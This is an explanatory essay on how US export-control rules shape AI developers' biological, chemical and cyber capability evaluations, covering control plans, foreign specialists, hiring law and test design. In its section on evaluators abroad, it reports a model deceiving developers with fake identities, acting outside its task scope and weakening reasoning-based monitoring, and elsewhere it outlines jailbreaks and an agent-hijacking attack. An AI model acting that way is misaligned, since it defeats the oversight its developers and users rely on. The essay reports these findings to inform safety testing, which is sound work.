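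A British specialist whose only restricted material fell under the ITAR would need only the DDTC approval. If the team waited for him, the test could begin on day 43 and end on day 64. He would also need a BIS license if the question set included ricin.

With authorizations already in place, the specialist can read material within their scope from the first day. If the model produces controlled technology on day 8 that the BIS license does not cover, a new application would take until day 70 on average. The company would have to withhold that output from her for the rest of the test, but she could still read everything the authorizations cover without waiting.

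On this timetable, a company that wants BIS approval on the first day should file at least nine weeks ahead, and preferably three months, because the statute gives the government up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President. DDTC registration has to come before that. A developer that waits until its model is finished to consider licenses will usually be too late.

### Writing a technology control plan

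A technology control plan is a written plan that limits and records who can see controlled information. It keeps foreign colleagues from seeing material they have no license for, and it helps show an agency that a licensed colleague will see only what the license covers. It does not authorize an export. Just Security recommends such plans for AI developers' internal models, noting that universities, national laboratories and defense companies already use them.

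The company first sets up storage separate from its ordinary shared drives. Every new output should go there until someone has classified it. Grading keys, reviewers' notes and backups belong there too. Team chat is easy to overlook, but an American evaluator who pastes a controlled passage into a general channel may release it to every foreign colleague who reads the message.

Next, the company grants access by name. The access list should give each person's export status, any license that covers them, and the files they may open. Permission for "the biosecurity team" is too broad, because new members would get access on joining. The list also has to cover the model. Restricting files achieves little if a foreign employee can ask an internal model with weaker safeguards the same questions.

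The third step is to log who opens each file and who prompts the model. Under the EAR, an inspection is a release when it reveals technology to a foreign person. An administrator who could open a restricted folder but never did has therefore received nothing, and a reliable log lets the company prove it. If something goes wrong, the company needs the log to find out who saw what before it decides whether to report itself to the agency. The logs may contain the model's outputs, so they need the same protection as the outputs themselves.

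Everyone on the team, including the foreign specialists, needs training before the test begins. They should know what counts as a release and whom to ask if they are unsure about a passage. They should also know to leave that passage closed until that person answers.

Finally, someone outside the evaluation team should audit the plan by comparing the logs with the access list. This can reveal an account that still works after its owner has left the project, or a reviewer who keeps moving files to the open area without checking them. Just Security also lists personnel screening and physical security, which in a small office might mean a closed room where other staff cannot see the screens.

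The most likely failure is a backlog. If an expert needs two hours to classify a transcript, 100 transcripts take five 40-hour weeks, which is longer than the test. The company could hire more reviewers, or have them classify only the transcripts its foreign specialists most need and leave the rest restricted. It may be tempted to relax the plan as a release date approaches, but a mistake could be expensive. Upadhyay puts the maximum civil penalty under the ITAR at more than $1.2 million per violation, and cites Boeing's agreement to pay $51 million over unauthorized transfers of defense technical data to foreign persons and related violations. The Boeing case shows that the government penalizes the release of information as well as goods, though it doesn't predict what an AI developer would face.

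### Splitting the work

A developer without a license can still use much of a foreign specialist's knowledge. The specialist designs the tasks from published papers and her own expertise, and U.S. persons run the model and read its answers. She may then see the scores and any output a reviewer has cleared. This works because the deemed export rule restricts what the developer releases to her, not what she tells the developer.

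The South African specialist in Boston might write a set of questions and a grading guide, recording the public source for each point. A U.S. person would check that the company has not added any controlled information, then run the questions. Two U.S. persons would grade the answers independently. They might tell her that the model scored 40 percent and that they disagreed about question six, but they would not send her the model's answer to that question.

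U.S.-person graders have to be careful when they comment on the model's answers to a foreign specialist. Saying "the answer was incomplete" normally reveals no controlled information, but explaining how the model got around a step she thought would stop it could release the controlled part of the answer. Even a copy of her own grading guide can become controlled if a colleague has corrected it using unpublished work.

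A foreign specialist who sees only the scores loses the chance to correct her own test. A low score might come from a gap in the model's knowledge, a badly worded question, or a correct answer reached by a method that the grading guide doesn't recognize. The specialist who wrote the question is often the best person to tell these cases apart, but she can't do so from a score. The U.S. graders probably know the subject less well than she does, since the company had reason to hire her.

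Splitting the work between foreign specialists and U.S. persons works worst for red-teaming and long conversations, because a red-teamer reads each answer before deciding what to try next. A foreign specialist could suggest a strategy in advance for a U.S. person to carry out, but the exchange would be slow, and the best follow-up question might depend on a detail the specialist isn't allowed to see. Splitting works better for short-answer tests, because the author can settle most of the grading rules beforehand.

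The company can still use some of the specialist's expertise by trying out the questions on harmless topics, where she can read every answer and correct the wording. It can also have a U.S. person with similar training describe the problem to her in general terms. Neither method lets her judge the most dangerous answers herself, so a company that expects to need her judgment should apply for a license early.

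### "U.S. persons only" and "citizens only" in hiring

A company that cannot get licenses in time may decide to reserve some roles for people who can see the controlled material without a license. It should describe those roles as open to "U.S. persons", because a "citizens only" rule is stricter than export law requires.

A job advertisement that says "U.S. citizens only, because of export controls" can violate section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code. That section prohibits employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status against "protected individuals" in hiring, recruitment or firing. Protected individuals are citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and asylees. The law makes an exception for discrimination that another law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. Ordinary deemed export rules do not trigger this exception, because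 they do not require anyone to be a citizen. The exception might apply to a role in an AI capability test that involves nuclear Restricted Data, if the role needs a security clearance that the government grants only to citizens.

The ban on citizenship-status discrimination does not protect visa holders, so a genuine "U.S. persons only" rule does not violate it. The law treats national-origin discrimination separately. If the company accepts a British-born green-card holder but turns away a Chinese-born one, export law offers no defense, because both are U.S. persons.

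In an April 2023 fact sheet, the Justice Department told employers that the ITAR and the EAR do not require or authorize them to limit jobs to U.S. citizens. It also advised them to keep their export checks separate from Form I-9, which they use to verify a new employee's right to work. Workers may choose which acceptable documents to show for Form I-9, and an employer that demands particular ones because of a worker's citizenship status can violate section 1324b.

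General Motors settled a similar case the same month and agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties. The Justice Department had found that the company combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work, and required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport to be employed. The case shows how a badly designed form can lead a company to break one law while trying to comply with another.

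An evaluation team can avoid this by asking about status in two stages. It first asks everyone assigned to controlled work whether they are a U.S. person, listing all the categories that qualify, and keeps the answers separate from the Form I-9 process. It then asks only those who answer no for the details that licensing requires, including current and past citizenships, so green-card holders don't have to say where they were born.

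The Justice Department's priorities have changed since the General Motors settlement. In August 2023 it sued SpaceX. It alleged that the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to hire them, wrongly claiming that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in early 2025, before any ruling on whether SpaceX had broken the law. Later that year it revived its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, which targets employers that prefer visa holders to American workers.

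A "citizens only" advertisement may therefore be less likely to attract a federal lawsuit than it was in 2023. But section 1324b is still law, and a rejected applicant can file a charge with the Justice Department within 180 days and pursue the case alone if the department does not. The new emphasis also creates a risk for developers that want to keep foreign specialists. A company that gets a license for a British expert after turning away a qualified American for the same job should have a record of why it chose the British expert.

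## What a test loses when only U.S. persons take part

Limiting a capability evaluation to U.S. persons avoids the licensing problem but may weaken the test. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that it will, though they give no data. No published study appears to have compared what a U.S.-only team and a mixed team found when testing the same model. Such a study would be awkward to run, because the developer would need licenses for the mixed team before it knew whether including that team would improve the test.

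The evidence is indirect, and how much a test loses depends heavily on who leaves. Because of the Australia Group exemption, the restriction mainly affects ITAR material, ricin, saxitoxin, and specialists from countries outside the group.

### Knowledge of a narrow field

Much of what a laboratory scientist knows never appears in print. A generalist who reads a model's advice can often tell whether it sounds reasonable, but it may take someone who has done the procedure to notice that an odd suggestion would work. If the company excludes that scientist because she is a foreign person, her colleagues might score the answer as harmless and never discover the mistake.

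The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio released in 2025, measures this kind of practical knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of 322 questions, written and reviewed by virologists who had or were pursuing doctorates. Each question presents a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A respondent gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts, who scored 22.1 percent on average. An expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent.

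The strict scoring makes these experts look less knowledgeable than they are. Someone who judges 80 percent of statements correctly would get a six-statement question entirely right only about 26 percent of the time, if her mistakes are independent. But a grader deciding whether a whole protocol works faces much the same problem, because one misjudged step can change the verdict.

A second test gives stronger evidence that expertise is narrow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about the language model Beam, describes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. SecureBio gave expert biologists questions matched to their own fields, and their median score was still below 31 percent. (The same report counts 279 questions in the full virology test, so OpenAI may be using a different version.) Neither result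 compares experts' scores inside and outside their fields, so the results don't show how much a team loses when a particular specialist leaves.

OpenAI also tested scientists on two sets of questions about laboratory protocols. The 80th-percentile score was 54 percent among 19 scientists with doctorates who answered questions about commonly published protocols. It was 36.4 percent among 12 scientists who answered questions about protocols that experts had used themselves and that were not available online. The two sets differ in other ways, and both groups were small, but the gap suggests that a company cannot always replace a missing specialist by giving another biologist the literature to read.

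GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent on the virology test, about two and a half times the experts' average. If a model knows more than most specialists about such problems, an ordinary specialist may not catch its mistakes or recognize its best answers. Excluding her might then weaken a capability test only slightly, while excluding one of the few people who can still judge those answers would weaken it much more. A developer should therefore consider which people it would exclude, rather than how many people with doctorates would remain.

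### Attempts, languages and styles of attack

The success of red-teaming depends partly on the size of the team, because a jailbreak that nine people miss may occur to the tenth. A smaller team is one of the easier problems to fix, since the company can hire more U.S. persons or pay the existing team for more hours.

A developer can also automate the attacks. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used computing equivalent to 200,000 hours on an A100 chip, not counting the attacking models. A program that writes attacks has no nationality, so running it involves no deemed export. But the restriction still applies to the people who read the results.

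Automated attackers can repeat themselves. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), researchers trained one model to provoke offensive replies from another. In one run, 78 percent of its test cases contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on a pattern that worked. The researchers concluded that people and programs complement each other because they tend to find different kinds of failure. Today's automated attackers are much more capable, but repetition could be a problem among human testers too, since ten people who learned their methods at the same company may try the same things.

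Foreign testers might bring different habits and languages. A model could refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Portuguese. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, reports that most red-teaming uses English and that teams often lack demographic diversity, and it warns that this can leave some risks undetected. This is weak evidence about export rules, because the studies it cites concern testers' race, gender and other characteristics rather than their nationality. Those studies also looked mainly for harms such as offensive output, where people from different groups may reasonably disagree, whereas whether a method would produce a toxin doesn't depend on who is reading it.

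A team of U.S. persons can still be multilingual. A naturalized citizen from Vietnam or a green-card holder from Brazil can test a model in their first language without a license. A developer that restricts its team can recover most of the lost language coverage by recruiting for languages, which it may not have done when the team included foreign persons.

### Mistakes in grading

Bad grading does more damage than a shortage of attempts. If a grader doesn't recognize an unusual method, she will mark it wrong however many times the test is run, and the developer may conclude that the model is less dangerous than it is. A grader can also mistake fluent nonsense for a working method. That could delay a release or lead to needless safeguards, but it is less dangerous to the public.

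Experts do make such mistakes. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific built a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons. Taking the most common expert answer to each question gives a score of only 80 percent. Earlier red-teaming studies cited in *STAR* found that raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. A disagreement between two graders from different laboratories can prompt someone to recheck an answer, but if the restriction leaves only one qualified grader, there is no second grade to compare with hers.

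Participants in an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do a task, are much easier to replace. In a 2025 Anthropic trial summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic found the participants through two contracting companies, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

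If a U.S.-persons rule cut each group from ten people to seven, the uncertainty about the difference between the groups would grow by roughly 20 percent. Recruiting three more U.S. persons with similar backgrounds for each group would undo that increase. Graders would be harder to replace than participants, because the result depends on their judgment. A developer that can get only a few licenses in time should use them for graders and specialists before trial participants.

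### An example with ten testers

Suppose ten people independently look for the one serious flaw in a model. Nine are generalists who each have a 5 percent chance of finding it, and one is a specialist with a 50 percent chance. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or about 32 percent, so the team finds it about 68 percent of the time.

Now suppose the specialist and two of the generalists are foreign persons, and the company has no license for any of them. For the last row of the table, also suppose that the specialist can advise the team without seeing the model's answers, and that not seeing them halves her chance of finding the flaw.

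| Team | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nine generalists and the specialist | 68% |
| Seven U.S. generalists | 30% |
| Ten U.S. generalists | 40% |
| Nine U.S. generalists and an equally good U.S. specialist | 68% |
| Seven U.S. generalists, advised by the foreign specialist | 48% |

Most of the loss comes from excluding the specialist. If she stayed and only the two foreign generalists left, the chance would be 65 percent. Matching her contribution would take 14 generalists, so replacing all three people with U.S. generalists would recover only a quarter of the loss. Replacing them with an equally good U.S. specialist and two U.S. generalists would recover all of it.

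These figures depend on the assumption that the specialist is ten times as likely as a generalist to find the flaw. If her chance were only 10 percent, the full team would find it 43 percent of the time, and ten U.S. generalists would find it 40 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it probably varies from one flaw to another.

The example also assumes that the testers work independently. If the generalists all had the same training and tried the same attacks, each additional one would add little to the team's chance of finding the flaw. In the extreme case, they would all find it or all miss it, so their combined chance would be 5 percent. Adding the specialist would raise that to about 53 percent. A team whose members think alike therefore loses more when it excludes someone who thinks differently.

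### How many specialists are foreign persons

U.S. science relies heavily on people born abroad. In 2021, 43 percent of scientists and engineers with doctorates working in the United States were foreign-born, according to *Foreign-born STEM talent remains key to U.S. research* (Axios, 2024), which summarized a National Science Board report. Among computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates, the share was about 58 percent. The 43 percent figure covers other fields besides the life sciences, so it is only a rough guide to the people who could judge a biological evaluation.

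A U.S.-persons rule would exclude fewer than 43 percent of the experts, because many people born abroad are now citizens. In 2023, 48 percent of the roughly 495,000 STEM workers born in China, including Hong Kong, were not U.S. citizens, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026). The figure was 59 percent for workers born in India and 43 percent for those born in Canada. Some of these noncitizens have green cards, so the rule would exclude even fewer people than these percentages suggest. The figures also cover all STEM workers, most of whom have no connection with weapons or AI.

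The rule probably affects younger researchers most. In 2024, people on temporary visas earned more than half of U.S. doctorates in fields such as computer science, engineering and mathematics, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. These graduates are usually foreign persons when they start work. Most stay in the country, and some later get green cards. A developer may therefore struggle to find a U.S. person who was doing the laboratory work last year, even if it can easily find a senior professor who is a U.S. person.

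The defense industry shows that restricted work doesn't have to exclude immigrants. AAU, an association of research universities, cites a 2022 finding that more than half of the STEM doctorate holders in defense-related industries were foreign-born. Many employers in those industries routinely handle ITAR data, so they must either get licenses or hire immigrants who have become U.S. persons. But they can plan their hiring over years, and a developer running a three-week test can't.

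These U.S. workforce statistics leave out specialists who live abroad. A developer might want the opinion of a virologist in London or Singapore more than that of anyone on its own staff.

### What evaluators abroad have found

The best evidence of what foreign evaluators contribute is the UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the institute tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some described "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of dangerous request. Others described product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI fixed the settings and used the jailbreaks to improve its monitoring.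 By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger.

Foreign evaluators found flaws that a leading U.S. developer had missed, but a U.S. team with the same access and three months to use it might have found many of them too. The institute had access to prototype safeguards, models without the usual refusals, and the reasoning of the systems that monitored for misuse. OpenAI also turned off the account bans that would have stopped an ordinary attacker. The institute may also employ Americans, since its location doesn't determine the nationality of its staff.

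According to the same announcement, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with an attack on the AI agent itself, the team could take control of the agent's computer session about 50 percent of the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI benefited from both teams' work, but the British team's dozen reports and the American team's two vulnerabilities can't be compared directly because the teams tested different things under different conditions.

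The British institute also tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It found that the model followed instructions about the content of its own reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability could make the reasoning less reliable for monitoring. The institute also found that up to 80 percent of reasoning summaries were missing during long simulated cyber tasks. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, quotes the institute as reporting that Astra submitted malicious code to a simulated open-source project outside the scope of its task and created fake identities to deceive the developers.

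Work on how a model reasons, or whether it stays within its instructions, usually doesn't require anyone to read a pathogen protocol, so a developer can keep foreign evaluators on it. Replacing an experienced evaluator also means losing knowledge of the developer's systems that qualifications don't reflect. OpenAI says that red-teaming firms it has used for several launches get to know its policies and safeguards and refine their attacks. An equally skilled American replacement would need time to catch up.

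### Who tested the models of 2026

OpenAI describes the outside testing of Astra in some detail. SecureBio tested its biological capabilities and some of its safeguards, and the security firm Irregular tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute did its own evaluations. Four private organizations, which OpenAI doesn't name, tried to jailbreak the model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI often gives the testers' qualifications, such as a doctorate in virology, but in describing the biological, cyber and jailbreak tests it doesn't give their nationality or say whether they were U.S. persons.

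Other developers describe the work differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists expert red-teaming, red-teaming with CAISI, and an uplift trial based on virology protocols. An earlier Anthropic card lists external testing by the UK AI Security Institute separately from CBRN evaluations. Meta's preparedness, red-teaming, alignment and security teams wrote its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers chemical, biological and cyber risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside parties to take part "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google considerable discretion.

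The name of an organization doesn't show who read the dangerous answers. SecureBio could assign only U.S. persons to a project, for example, and a company's in-house team could include people from ten countries. Anyone judging a finished test should therefore ask the developer whether it kept any specialist from seeing part of the material and, if so, who graded that part. The developer could answer without identifying anyone or revealing the material.

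### The case for restricting access

The security case is strongest where test results would be immediately useful to an attacker. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a flaw in a widely used open-source database system and wrote an exploit that worked on the latest release at the time. Irregular withheld the technical details because some systems might still be vulnerable. Anyone who copied the test transcript would have had a way into other people's servers. A software company can fix such a flaw, but nobody can withdraw a method for producing a pathogen once the method has spread.

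An evaluation team is also a good target for a foreign intelligence service because the team has the grading keys, the most dangerous transcripts, and often a version of the model without safeguards. A foreign government can pressure its own citizens by threatening their relatives or refusing to renew their passports, which would be harder to do to Americans. China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An honest specialist might come under this pressure years after being hired, so a background check at hiring would find nothing wrong.

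A leak could also do much more harm than excluding one specialist. Excluding the specialist lowers the chance of finding a flaw, though another tester may find it anyway. A single leak could permanently give a hostile state or a terrorist group the information. On this view, a developer should accept a somewhat weaker test to avoid a small chance of a much worse outcome.

The United States also has its own experts. CAISI has found flaws that developers missed, and the national laboratories employ weapons specialists with knowledge that few civilians have. When an AI test covers nuclear topics, much of the material may require a security clearance anyway, so the test loses little by excluding a foreign specialist from that part.

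A team of only U.S. persons can work faster because it can discuss a transcript as soon as the model produces it. A mixed team without licenses has to wait for someone to classify the transcript first. In practice, the alternative to a U.S.-only team is often this slower mixed team, rather than one that shares everything.

These arguments are persuasive for unpatched software flaws, nuclear weapons information and the worst biological transcripts. They don't justify keeping a Canadian virologist from a set of questions drawn from published papers. No good public figures show how often evaluation results leak or whether foreign staff are responsible. A rule about testers' nationality also would not have prevented recent incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, in which its models reached the public internet during cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Irregular. The British institute had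 deliberately enabled internet access, while Irregular had meant its test to be isolated.

### Nationality compared with individual vetting

A U.S.-persons rule is a poor screen for vulnerability to foreign pressure. It admits a naturalized citizen with parents in Shanghai, who could face the same threats as a colleague on a visa, but excludes a Briton with no ties to a hostile state. About half of the China-born STEM workers in the 2023 statistics were naturalized U.S. citizens. The company can't exclude people by birthplace instead, because that would be national-origin discrimination.

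Individual vetting looks at a person's actual ties and conduct. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the ITAR already use this approach for certain transfers. Section 126.18 allows an organization to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, continuing business ties or contact with government agents. The section is meant for approved foreign recipients and their staff, so a U.S. developer can't use it to avoid getting authorization for its own foreign employees. But it shows that DDTC doesn't always treat nationality as a sufficient measure of risk.

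Vetting everyone can work better than admitting only U.S. persons, even if foreign persons are riskier as a group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool of possible testers contains 1,000 foreign persons and 5,000 U.S. persons, and that one person in each group would leak results. The risk per person is then five times as high among the foreign persons. A U.S.-persons rule stops one of the two leakers and excludes 999 trustworthy people. If the company instead vets everyone, and vetting catches half of all leakers but wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else, it also stops one leaker on average but excludes only about 300 trustworthy people.

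If vetting caught only one leaker in five, however, the U.S.-persons rule would stop more leaks. With these numbers, using both methods would stop more leaks than either alone, so a company that cared only about leaks would use both. Which method is better depends on how well vetting works and how much the company values the people the rule excludes. Nobody has published the figures needed to settle this for AI evaluations, so the claim that vetting predicts risk better than U.S.-person status is plausible but unproven.

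Vetting is also hard for a private company to do well. Just Security describes a California law under which an employer that uses an outside investigator must tell the employee about the inquiry, get written permission, and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can keep companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists vetting among the things federal agencies may help AI companies with. The government could then keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

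Just Security recommends matching the scrutiny of employees to their access. Most employees would need only a check of their export status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Anyone who runs a CBRN or cyber evaluation would undergo a closer review of foreign contacts, and the few who can copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the strictest checks. For those few, a company could adapt the government's security clearance guidelines, which consider foreign influence alongside other factors, such as financial trouble, that can make an American vulnerable too.

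For most roles, this approach is better than a blanket rule because it uses more information about each person and also covers U.S. persons. But it doesn't replace a license, and Just Security accepts that developers will probably have to keep Chinese nationals out of some CBRN evaluations.

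## Cutting or replacing parts of the test

A developer that admits only U.S. persons to a test still has to store, log and classify the test's transcripts. A narrower test avoids much of that work. For example, if nobody asks the model about ricin, it produces no controlled answers on that topic, so the developer needs no license for it and can keep its release date.

The developer gets these savings, but other people would bear most of the harm from a missed danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a topic has a 1 percent chance of hiding a danger that would cost society $10 billion, of which the developer would pay $500 million through lawsuits and lost business. Testing the topic would reliably find the danger in time to prevent the harm, but the delay would cost the developer $20 million. On average, the test would prevent $100 million in losses to society, but only $5 million of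 that would be the developer's, so a company that considered only its own costs would leave the topic out.

Legal liability reduces this incentive. The developer may still be responsible for controlled answers that users obtain after release. According to Just Security, this may be true even if they use a jailbreak. Leaving out a topic therefore prevents deemed exports during the test but not exports afterwards. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025), a submission from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, adds that victims of a biological attack might sue a developer for negligence, especially if it had ignored industry best practices. But a serious epidemic could cost far more than the developer could pay.

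It is unclear whether any developer has narrowed a test because of export rules. Bloomfield and colleagues predict this but give no example, and OpenAI's submission to the White House (Lehane, 2025) gives none either. The lack of examples is weak evidence either way, since a company has little reason to announce such a decision. Tests can also have the same gaps for other reasons. Hopkins and colleagues say that the biology benchmarks in developers' safety reports are costly to run, and a company may drop a topic to keep its methods secret or to release a model sooner.

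### Questions limited to public information

A test that uses only public information can still cover many topics, and foreign colleagues can read all of its questions. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe how they built such a test with export rules in mind. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The paper reports 4,157 questions, though at least one other paper gives 3,668.

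The team wrote questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or forms one component of it. They removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. Finally, the team assessed the publication against the ITAR and the EAR with help from outside lawyers.

WMDP is a documented case of export rules influencing the contents of a test, but it doesn't show that developers narrow their private tests. Its creators were publishing the questions publicly, so licenses for a few named colleagues would not have helped. They also wanted to keep sensitive information from attackers, which would have been a reason to remove many of the same questions even without export rules.

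The multiple-choice format also makes compliance easier. A model can answer with a single letter, so an expert has no long transcript to classify.

Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions they had removed and used them as a private test to check whether the public questions were a good substitute for the sensitive ones. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after "unlearning", a method of removing selected knowledge from a model. The result supports using public questions as a proxy, but it covers only two models, both old and small by 2026 standards, and both sets of questions were multiple choice.

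Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They consider a low score more informative, since it suggests the model lacks the necessary knowledge. But advanced models are unlikely to score low unless their developers have deliberately removed that knowledge. In the 2024 paper, Yi-34B already answered 76 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

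WMDP is therefore of limited use for deciding whether to release a leading model, but researchers still use it to compare unlearning methods. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to compare methods on two small models.

### Harmless organisms as stand-ins

A developer can also replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one that requires similar laboratory skills. Much of the information about common laboratory organisms is public or needs no license for most people, so a team of U.S. and non-U.S. persons can usually work on the task together. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that used this approach and shows how much work a fuller test involves.

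The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently in a real laboratory on five tasks modeled on stages of virus research. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who measured the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

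The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so that completing all five would not amount to making a dangerous virus. They could study general skills, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination, but not whether a model would help someone solve problems specific to a dangerous pathogen.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Still, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from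 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that cited this trial as proof that AI models give novices no help would be overstating its results.

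Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models and more practiced users might do better. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants.

The trial also suggests that a developer that replaces laboratory work with written questions may overestimate how much a model helps a beginner. The researchers chose models that had done well on biology benchmarks, but participants struggled to get accurate answers from them on the most technical task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

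Harmless tasks do not completely remove the export problem. The models in the trial ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so a participant who strayed from the task could in principle have received controlled information. The published eligibility criteria covered age, availability, English and laboratory experience, but did not mention citizenship.

Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models. A company with three weeks for a test would leave out a trial like this even without export controls.

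### Automated grading

With automated grading, a program compares the model's answers with a key, and only a few U.S. persons need to read the transcripts. This works best when success is easy to measure, such as whether a multiple-choice answer is correct or a simulated cyberattack reached its target. Hong and colleagues used laboratory instruments to count living cells and check DNA, so their results did not depend on anyone's opinion of a written plan.

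Written plans are harder to grade with a program. A program can make the same mistakes as a human grader, and those mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed when few people read the transcripts.

Spot checks help if the person doing them has the right expertise. Suppose a program grades 500 answers and wrongly marks ten dangerous ones as harmless. A specialist who reads 50 answers at random has about a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and reading 100 raises the chance to about 90 percent. If the checker has to be a U.S. person and no U.S. person on the team knows the field well enough, even reading all 500 might not reveal the errors.

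### Reports without the details

A developer can run the whole test and circulate only the scores and general conclusions. This keeps the test intact but makes the results less useful to other people. The Law Reform Institute, for example, withheld so much about its trial that readers could not tell which model posed the greatest risk or whether later models were safer.

Scores allow some comparison between models. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, got four out of ten questions right on a test called "World-Class Biology", while the earlier model o3 got 1.5. The newer model did better, but with only ten questions, a single answer changes the score by ten percentage points. An outsider who hasn't seen the questions also can't judge how closely they relate to weapons.

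A developer can give readers more information by publishing some questions and reporting separate scores for the public and private ones, much as Li and colleagues did with their 122 withheld questions. If the scores are similar, outsiders can get some idea of what the private questions measure from the public ones.

Stripped reports can also cause problems inside the company. An engineer improving a safety filter needs to know what got past it, and a score does not include that.

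### Handing the sensitive parts to the government

A developer can leave testing on the most sensitive topics to CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing center, or to national laboratories whose staff have security clearances. Cleared specialists can test nuclear topics in full and read answers that the developer could not show to its own foreign employees. However, the government may not be able to share all the details with the developer. If the developer learns only that its model failed, its engineers have to guess what to fix, and the public may learn even less.

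CAISI's capacity is another problem. Hopkins and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that CAISI's practice of running evaluations in-house was "unscalable" and could delay product launches. Lehane's letter, written the same day, asked the government to give CAISI enough staff, including experts on advanced models. These documents are from 2025, so they do not show how many models CAISI could test in late 2026. But they suggest that a developer that avoids waiting for a license might still have to wait for government testing.

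Lehane also asked the government to exempt sensitive technical data from the Freedom of Information Act when companies share it voluntarily with CAISI. The act gives the public a right to request federal records, so without an exemption a company might hesitate to hand over its most revealing transcripts.

Hopkins and colleagues propose reducing the bottleneck by having CAISI write standards and the National Institute of Standards and Technology accredit private evaluators. They expect a certificate from such an evaluator to help a developer defend itself against lawsuits, which would give companies a reason to test more. But accreditation would not authorize exports, so a private evaluator would still need a license to show certain material to its own foreign staff. The developer would have passed part of the licensing problem to another company.

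### Leaving a topic out

Omitting a topic loses the most information, because the developer learns nothing about the model's abilities in that area. Results on other topics are a poor substitute, since a model that does badly on questions about pathogens may still be good at chemistry, and a model that does badly on both may still write effective malicious software.

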